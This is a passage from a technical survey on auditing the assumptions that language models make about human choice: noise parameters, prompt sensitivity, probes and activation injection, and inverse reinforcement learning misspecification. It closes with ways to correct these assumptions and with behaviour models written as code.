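When an experimenter changes one detail in a prompt, a language model may also change its assumptions about details the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini play a shopper considering 40 grocery products at 11 prices. When they raised a product's price in the prompt and asked the model to fill in missing details, it also gave a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiry date. As the price increased, the simulated shoppers' demand rose before it fell, whereas demand among about 1,000 real people fell steadily.

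The same thing could happen when an experimenter raises the stakes. A model might assume that someone choosing between prizes of $20,000 is richer or more careful than someone choosing between prizes of $20, and its answer would then reflect both the higher stakes and the different person. Asking the model to describe the person in each version would help reveal this.

Adding details to the prompt reduces the problem, but Gui and Toubia found that it also draws the model's attention to things a real shopper might not consider. They got better results by telling the model how the experiment worked. In an audit, the prompt could say that a computer had set the prizes at random and that the same person might have faced different ones. However, revealing what the experimenter is varying may lead the model to give the textbook answer.

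Answers also depend on features that should not matter, such as the actions' labels and order. When the payoffs in Foster's game gave no reason to favour either action, Gemma 4 31B chose whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies. Because each action came first in half of the prompts, it chose each action exactly 50% of the time, and that average alone would have suggested an even mixture. When another model, Nemotron, had to answer immediately, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often under the label Z than under the label W.

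Foster used 12 versions of every prompt to separate such effects from responses to the payoffs. An audit needs similar variation, along with paraphrases and irrelevant changes such as the person's name or the colour of the cup. A change in the model's answer is meaningful only if it is larger than the spread across these versions. If a new name moves a prediction by three percentage points, a rise from 70% to 72% after doubling the rewards is no evidence that the model responded to the rewards.

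Emotional wording needs its own control. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured how steeply seven models discounted delayed rewards in their own choices. Wording about pressure multiplied the discount rate by 2.8 in a fresh conversation and by 12.6 as a follow-up after the model had already answered. A stressful scenario that never mentioned pressure seemed to multiply the rate by 1.4, but the effect disappeared once the researchers excluded sets of answers that gave the same letter to every question. An experimenter asking about a hurried person should therefore use fresh conversations and check that the model isn't just repeating one letter.

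Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's answers. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five cues meant to influence a model's decisions with a neutral passage that only resembled an instruction. An audit could similarly compare the effect of adding "she is in a hurry" with the effect of adding a sentence of the same length, such as "she is in the kitchen".

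Another control replaces the person with a program that always picks the option worth more points. The predicted chance of that choice should then rise to 100%. If the model makes the same prediction for the person, it has probably worked out the best option instead of predicting what someone would do.

A model's stated assumptions should also agree with its predictions. The experimenter can ask the model whether people choose more carefully when more is at stake. If it answers yes and treats every point as equally valuable, its prediction in the drinks example should rise above 84% when the rewards double. If it predicts 72%, its general statement about people is a poor guide to its predictions.

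### Reading and changing beliefs inside a model

An experimenter with access to a model's weights can change its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, as well as its prompt. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this with the two trained versions of Gemma from the flight task. One was trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses (Bayes-trained) and the other on the right answers (oracle-trained).

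The researchers first trained probes to read each model's beliefs about the user from its activations. For each feature of a flight, such as price, a probe was trained to predict the probabilities that the Bayesian Assistant gave to the five possible weights. The beliefs became readable from about the 15th of Gemma's 42 layers. After four rounds, the probes' predictions had an average KL divergence from the Assistant's beliefs of 0.25 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 for the oracle-trained one. A uniform guess would score 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature, and probes of the original Gemma did no better.

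To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers injected new ones. They averaged the activations from the 500 training conversations in which the Assistant was most convinced of a particular preference, such as one for short flights. They mixed this average in equal parts with the model's own activations, across eight layers and about 33 tokens (words or parts of words) of a different conversation. They also gave the Assistant the same belief to work out what the model should do. Depending on the preference, the new belief changed the Assistant's recommendation in 31% to 38% of conversations.

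A model that acts on its beliefs should switch to the same flight as the Assistant in those conversations and keep its original choice in the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates in the two groups, so a model that never switched would score 0.5. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained one 0.52. Injecting random activations of the same strength barely changed any recommendations, so the effect came from the content of the injection, not the disturbance. When the Bayes-trained model failed to follow the Assistant, it usually kept its original flight. When it did switch, it chose the right flight about 84% of the time.

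The researchers also had a program choose flights using only the beliefs that the probes read from each model. For the Bayes-trained model, the program agreed with the Assistant 86% of the time, and the model itself agreed 84% of the time. For the oracle-trained model, the figures were 78% and 69% respectively, so that model contained information about users that it didn't use in its recommendations.

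The gap between 0.77 and 0.52 may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layers and tokens for the injection by testing them on the Bayes-trained model. The result also depends on the base model. The injection had a weaker effect on a Bayes-trained Llama 3.1 8B and almost none on Qwen 2.5 7B, even though Bayesian teaching had greatly improved Qwen's recommendations. Qwen may use its beliefs in a way that this injection doesn't affect, or it may choose flights without using them.

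### What models state and what probes find

The beliefs in the flight task concern what a user wants. Sobotka and colleagues studied beliefs about how an opponent behaves, which are closer to an attributed behaviour model. They compared what probes could read from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B with the same models' answers to direct questions. The study used a repeated two-action game, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

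The probes were more accurate than the models' statements for four of the five quantities tested, including the opponent's strategy in the repeated game and an opponent's hidden card in poker. The exception was the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the activations. An experimenter who asks only direct questions could therefore underestimate how much a model has worked out about someone.

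A probe might also do some of the computation itself, since the experimenter trains it to give correct answers. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training an equally simple predictor on the raw history of the game. The predictor did nearly as well as the probe at identifying the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. It did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, so the model must have computed those itself.

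The models made poor use of this information when they had to name a move without reasoning first. In about 95% of the repeated games, a program that made the best reply to the probe's estimate of the opponent would have earned more than the model did. Part of the reason was a bias towards the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best reply, but was much less decisive when the best reply was B. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, used its stated beliefs about the opponent almost fully in games with two actions, but a gap reappeared in games with three.

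### Why a readable belief may not be a used one

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but only an intervention can show whether the model's answer depends on it. The information could be like a spreadsheet column that anyone can read but no formula refers to, so changing it has no effect on the totals.

Models' answers often seem not to depend on the information a probe finds. In the upper layers of the Bayes-trained Gemma, probes could still decode the belief about the user, but injecting a different belief there no longer changed the recommendation. In one of Sobotka and colleagues' tests, the larger models chose the best reply most often in the version where the probes were worst at identifying the opponent's type. The models may have based their moves on the history and the payoffs without inferring the opponent's type. When the researchers pushed the activations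 towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy, the models' play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found an even weaker effect. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid with a key and a locked door, and could estimate from its activations how close it was to settling on a move (a correlation of 0.77 with the true figure). But pushing the same activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction.

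Okcu and colleagues point out that a model may still use the information when an intervention fails. The activations they edited revealed how decided the model was, which is different from the move it favoured. The information may also be spread too widely for a small edit to matter. In the flight task, an injection across eight layers and four tokens produced the right switch in 24% of the test conversations that called for one, compared with 82% across 32 tokens.

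Editing the written reasoning worked much better in the grid. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model almost always switched to it if it was still undecided, and switched in 62.5% of cases even when it was at least 95% sure of its eventual move. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in 9.6% of cases. An experimenter could make a similar edit to an assumption about people in a model's written reasoning, replacing "she will probably pick the better drink" with "people often slip in choices like this", and see whether the model gives the better drink a lower probability. The edit would have to avoid recommending an answer, because the model might just follow the suggestion.

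None of these studies looked for the β that a model attributes to someone. Simulated agents would make this possible, because each agent's β is known and can serve as the label for training a probe. The experimenter would train the probe on activations recorded after the model has read an agent's past choices, and vary the utility gaps so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting how often the agent chose the better option.

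The next step would be to take activations from histories of careful agents and inject them into a prompt about an erratic one. If the model uses one noise level for both forward and inverse questions, its answers to both should change by the same amount. In the tea example, raising the attributed β from 0.25 to 1 should raise both the predicted chance that a tea-lover takes tea and the model's confidence that someone who took tea prefers it from 62% to 88%. The probability it assigns to the colleague preferring tea before seeing any choice should stay at 50%. If only the confidence about preferences rose, the injection would probably have made the model overreact to evidence without changing what it assumes about people.

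## Whether results on simulated agents hold for real people, and how to use them

Simulated agents have only the biases their designer thought of, and they live in tidy worlds with a complete list of options and rewards. A language model could therefore pass the whole audit and still misread people. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence of observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models of choice. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual name in computer science for inferring rewards from behaviour.)

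Even softmax choice can mislead in this way. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) discusses an example in which a commuter can drive or take a red bus. Suppose β is 1 and the commuter values one way of travelling 1 unit more than the other. A softmax observer who starts from even odds and sees the commuter drive becomes 73% sure that they prefer driving. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the same choice makes the observer 79% sure. The observer is more confident because a softmax agent would take a bus more often when there are two, but this commuter doesn't care about the colour of buses. A language model that answered 79% would therefore match the reference observer exactly but be wrong about the commuter.

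Failing the audit is more informative than passing it. If the prompt states the utilities and includes a long record of an agent's choices, and the language model still overestimates β fourfold, the complexity of real people cannot explain the error. The prompt must include that information because a model that assumes typical human behaviour may be right about people and wrong about an unusual agent whose choices it has barely seen. Simulated agents also allow a check that human data rarely permit, because their rewards are known, whereas nobody can be certain what a volunteer wants.

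An experimenter can also have people act out a known plan. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), ten people performed their own versions of ten scripts, such as patrolling a grid or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. This gave the researchers human moves for which they knew the intended script. Their method has a language model write short programs that reproduce a player's moves. A rigid program format worked as well as the alternatives on scripted agents, but a looser format worked better on people, which the researchers would not have found by testing only on scripted agents.

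### Using recovered parameters to predict errors about people

A stronger test would use the parameters recovered from simulations to predict the language model's mistakes about people. The experimenter would first estimate the attributed β on simulated agents and fix that value. People would then make choices for points exchangeable for money, and the experimenter would estimate their β from half of those choices. The two values would predict how far the language model's forecasts differ from the choices in the other half.

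For example, if the attributed β is 1 and people's β is 0.25, the calculated errors are:

| Gap between the options | Language model's forecast | People who take the better option | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73% | 56% | 17 points |
| 2 points | 88% | 62% | 26 points |
| 4 points | 98% | 73% | 25 points |
| 8 points | 100% | 88% | 12 points |

The error should rise and then fall as the gap grows. If the observed errors follow this pattern, the β recovered from simulations also describes what the model assumes about real people. If the model instead overestimates by 10 points at every gap, it is overconfident, but the experiment has not confirmed the β.

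The same design works for biases. If the audit shows that a model assumes people weigh probabilities accurately, the model should underestimate how many people prefer a 10% chance of $100 to a sure $15. The choices between gambles that Liu and colleagues used would suit this test. As of December 2026, no known study has used parameters recovered from simulated agents to predict a language model's errors on held-out human choices.

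### Matching people's behaviour or people's judgements

An experimenter who moves from simulated agents to real people has to choose whether to compare the language model's assumptions with how people behave or with how people interpret each other's behaviour. These standards differ because people also seem to overestimate how closely others' choices follow their preferences.

The main evidence on people's judgements is the experiment with 47 choices between sweets or electric shocks, in which people's rankings closely matched a softmax observer's. Jern and colleagues found that two other rules, which also make better options more likely to be chosen, fitted the sweets data almost as well, so the match doesn't identify the exact rule people assume.

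Another experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. Thirty participants compared eight pairs of observations, some of which differed only in how often someone had made the same choice. If people never made mistakes when choosing, a repeated choice would add no information. But participants judged it to be stronger evidence of a preference, and their answers agreed with the softmax observer in all eight pairs. So people seem to assume that others are nearly rational, but allow for some noise or hidden motives. How much they allow for probably depends on the situation. The researchers point out, for example, that few people would expect someone to waver between $10 and $20.

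In the tea example, suppose human onlookers assume a β of 1 when the colleague's true β is 0.25. After seeing the colleague choose one cup of tea, they would be 88% sure that the colleague prefers tea, when they should be only 62% sure. A language model that also answered 88% would match the onlookers' judgment but overestimate how likely the colleague is to prefer tea. An assistant that buys drinks should therefore use a model that answers 62%. The 88% answer is more useful for a robot that has to move in ways that make its intentions clear to bystanders, because it has to predict what they will conclude.

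Many studies score goal inference by how well it matches human judgements, so a system can score high and still be wrong about what people want. People also differ in how they make these judgements. For 21 of the 39 participants who ranked choices between shocks, a rule based on one feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks, fitted better than the softmax observer, and the best-fitting feature varied from person to person.

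### What a wrong behaviour model costs

Mistaken assumptions about people can do more damage than the irrationality itself. Chan and colleagues compared observers who knew an agent's type of irrationality with observers who always assumed softmax choice with a β of 10. The harm from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between the types of irrationality. In one of their examples, which resembles the fork, the softmax observer mistook an agent's short-sightedness for a strong preference for the nearby reward.

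An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a robot that watches someone buy a product in flashy packaging. The robot wrongly assumes that they could properly evaluate the cheaper product, so it infers that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is, by their true preferences, the worst of the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite preferences.

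Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes in the assumed model of behaviour are harmless in principle, for an observer with unlimited data who finds rewards that explain the behaviour under that model. The table gives their results for an observer who assumes softmax choice. Here, a plan means a specification of what to do in every situation.

| What the observer gets wrong | Inferred rewards give the right best plan | Inferred rewards rank all plans correctly |
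|---|---|---|
| β, by the same factor everywhere | Yes | Yes |
| The choice rule, if the best actions are still the most likely | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| What the person's actions lead to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

An error in β is harmless here because it only scales the inferred utilities up or down. If β varies between situations, for example because the person is sometimes tired, the second row applies. A short planning horizon is worse, because a short-sighted person's most likely action may not be the best one. An observer that assumes perfect choice has no guarantee against any kind of error.

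These guarantees require exact agreement. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the rewards. They measure the distance between two sets of rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both sets rank all plans identically. However small the error in the discount factor, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, and at 0.5 the two sets of rewards are almost unrelated. The same holds for errors about the outcomes of actions.

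A loan shows how a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred preferences. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 per year is indifferent to receiving $9,500 now and repaying $10,000 in a year, because 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500. An observer that assumes a factor of 0.9 calculates that the loan is worth $500 to the person and expects them to want it. When the person is indifferent, the observer infers a dislike of debt worth $500. If the loan were a hundred times larger, the inferred dislike would be worth $50,000. The theorem allows offsetting gains and losses of any size, so the mistake can be arbitrarily large.

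Restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. If an agent gets a reward for only one event, for instance, the discount factor doesn't affect which plan is best. But the restriction helps only if the person's true rewards satisfy it.

Skalse and Abate also proved that softmax inference has no general protection against tiny changes in behaviour. A colleague who takes tea 50.1% of the time and one who takes it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but prefer opposite drinks. The proof treats these preferences as completely opposed because its distance measure ignores how strong they are. Bringing the wrong drink to someone who barely cares does little harm. It could do more harm if the person has a strong preference but chooses almost at random because their β is very low.

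Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They too found a bad worst case. When actions vary continuously, a person could differ very slightly from the assumed model, in exactly the actions the observer happens to see, and the squared error in the inferred reward could exceed half of its largest possible value. But they also proved a bound on the average error:

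average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

The constant c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. The bound requires the probability of each action to change smoothly with the reward, in a way called strongly log-concave. Roughly, once a higher reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. Most ordinary choices seem to satisfy this, but the researchers found a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

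The researchers tested the result with short-sighted agents, with agents that misjudged the effects of their actions, and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The people tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the observer models that mixed this program with near-perfect play. The more closely the model resembled the human players, the more accurately the observer inferred where they were trying to land, and small errors in the model never caused sudden large errors in the inference.

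The two groups' results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one correct reward, and their experiments had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so large gains and losses couldn't offset each other. Skalse and Abate allow any rewards, and object that the squared error can be small even when two sets of rewards rank plans in opposite orders. An assistant that has to work out everything a person cares about is closer to Skalse and Abate's case than one that chooses between a few known goals, which is closer to Hong and colleagues' experiments.

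For a wrong β to be harmless, the observer must also have unlimited data, and the utility scale must not be fixed in advance. In the tea example, the scale is fixed and the observer sees only one choice, so assuming too high a β makes it overconfident. If an audit finds only a wrong β, users have reason to distrust mainly the model's confidence, but if it finds a wrong horizon, discount factor or belief, they have reason to distrust the model's conclusions even after many observations.

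### Correcting the model after an audit

The simplest correction is to rescale the likelihoods. If a language model's answers imply a β of 1 and people's β is 0.25, a program can raise each predicted probability to the power 0.25, then divide each result by the total so that they sum to 100%. A prediction of 88% for tea and 12% for coffee then becomes 62% and 38%. This requires an estimate of people's β on the same utility scale, and simulations can't provide that estimate.

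Rescaling can also hide a mistaken assumption about foresight. In the fork example, a language model that assumes long foresight predicts that 98% of people will take the far path. Dividing its log odds by four lowers this to 73%, but the right figure for people who look only three steps ahead is 27%, which no rescaling can reach. If the model's predictions were right and it only updated too strongly on evidence, rescaling would improve its conclusions about preferences but make its predictions of behaviour worse. For example, a correct 62% prediction would become 53%.

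A second option is to state the behaviour model in the prompt, for example that the person takes the better drink 62% of the time when it is worth 2 points more. This is easy to change for each person, but a language model may not use what it is told. Gemma received correct conclusions about users' preferences and still recommended the wrong flights. A vague warning that people are biased might make the model exaggerate their biases, as GPT-4.1 did when told to act like someone highly susceptible to bias. After changing the prompt, the experimenter should repeat the forward and inverse questions and check that answers to unrelated questions have stayed the same.

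Retraining on simulated interactions can change a model's behaviour more thoroughly, and Bayesian teaching shows that the effect can carry over to new tasks. The risk is that the teacher's assumptions also carry over, including the assumption that users never make mistakes. If experimenters retrain a model on the audit's own agents, a passing result afterwards would mean almost nothing. They would need to test the model on new kinds of agents and on human choices not used in training.

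### Behaviour models written as code

Another approach moves the assumptions out of the language model's weights and into a program that people can read. An early version is *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 translated short stories about a game show into code that described the locations of trophies, locked doors and keys, and the rules for using them. A planning algorithm then calculated the shortest route to each trophy, and a softmax rule with an explicit β gave the probability of each of the player's moves. The researchers chose the planner and the softmax rule, so the assumptions about how people behave came from them rather than from GPT-3.5.

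Across 18 stories, NIPE's probabilities correlated at 0.93 with the judgements of 46 people. GPT-4 reached 0.66 when it answered directly, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.10. In one story, a silver trophy is three steps south of Alice and a bronze one is five. She walks four steps south. People and NIPE concluded that she wanted bronze, since she had walked past the silver, but both language models favoured silver. GPT-4 also often ignored an unusual rule that keys open only doors of a different colour. These models are long out of date, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The comparison was with people's judgements of fictional players, so it can't show whether the β was right for real players.

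Anyone can read NIPE's assumptions and dispute them, including the assumption that players are more likely to want trophies that are easier to reach. NIPE also doesn't model systematic biases, as the researchers acknowledge, so a player with a short planning horizon would lead it to wrong inferences.

Jha and colleagues had the language model write the behaviour model too. Their system, ROTE, prompts it to produce many short Python programs that could explain a player's moves, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that fit those moves. Each program predicts one action, which gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε equally. ROTE was more accurate than imitation learning, *AutoToM* and direct questioning of a language model, both on scripted agents and on people acting out the scripts. It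 predicted those people's next moves about as well as human observers did, but the observers were better at anticipating goal-directed behaviour, such as collecting the pink blocks.

Because the programs are readable, a reviewer can see that ROTE gives players the same error rate, ε, however much is at stake. The reviewer could replace ε with a rate that falls as the stakes rise. But ROTE predicts actions and doesn't infer goals. A program that predicts someone will walk to the kitchen every morning fits both a person who wants coffee and a person who wants company, and an assistant would need to know which of these the person wants.

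A natural next step would be to have the language model write a planner with separate entries for the reward, β, horizon and beliefs. The experimenter could then change one entry at a time and rerun the audit. Reading the code would show which β the program uses, but not whether that value suits the person. The objection to simulated agents would also apply here, because the program could contain only the biases that the language model wrote into it, and a model trained on textbooks may well write the kind of planner they describe.

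### Predicting choices and explaining them

A behaviour model that predicts people's choices may still be wrong about why they make them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, May 2026) distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible reason for it, and identifying what produced it. Accurate predictions are evidence only of the first. A language model could predict a choice between gambles from patterns in earlier data, then give loss aversion as the reason because psychologists often do.

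Wang proposes four requirements for claiming an explanation. Researchers should state exactly what they are trying to explain, rule out systems that only predict and have an explanation added afterward, use evidence suited to the claim, and limit the claim to what they tested. To show that loss aversion explains a choice, for example, they could change which outcomes count as losses and check whether the choices change as predicted. Wang counts recovering known mechanisms from synthetic agents as useful evidence, which supports the audit's design.

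If a recovered β of 1 reproduces a language model's answers, it predicts the model's behaviour, but the model may not contain anything that works like a noise level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) argues that Bayesian models can still be useful descriptions of systems that are only roughly Bayesian, and that the places where the description fails help to show how the system works. Changing the model's internal activations, as in the flight experiments, would be a more direct test of what produces its answers.

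A β fitted to people's choices has the same limitation, because it can reflect the effects of anything the experimenter left out. Jern and colleagues mention calorie counts, a liking for variety and a wish to avoid waste as hidden influences on someone's choice of sweets.

Good predictions are often all an assistant needs, but that depends on what it does with them. Suppose a colleague takes tea on 62% of days. They may prefer tea and sometimes pick the wrong drink, or they may enjoy both and like to alternate. A β of 0.25 predicts the 62% in either case, but an assistant that treats every coffee as a mistake would bring tea every day, which would suit the colleague only if they prefer tea. The daily record can help distinguish the two explanations. If the colleague likes variety, having tea yesterday should make coffee more likely today, whereas independent random errors would leave today's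 odds unchanged.
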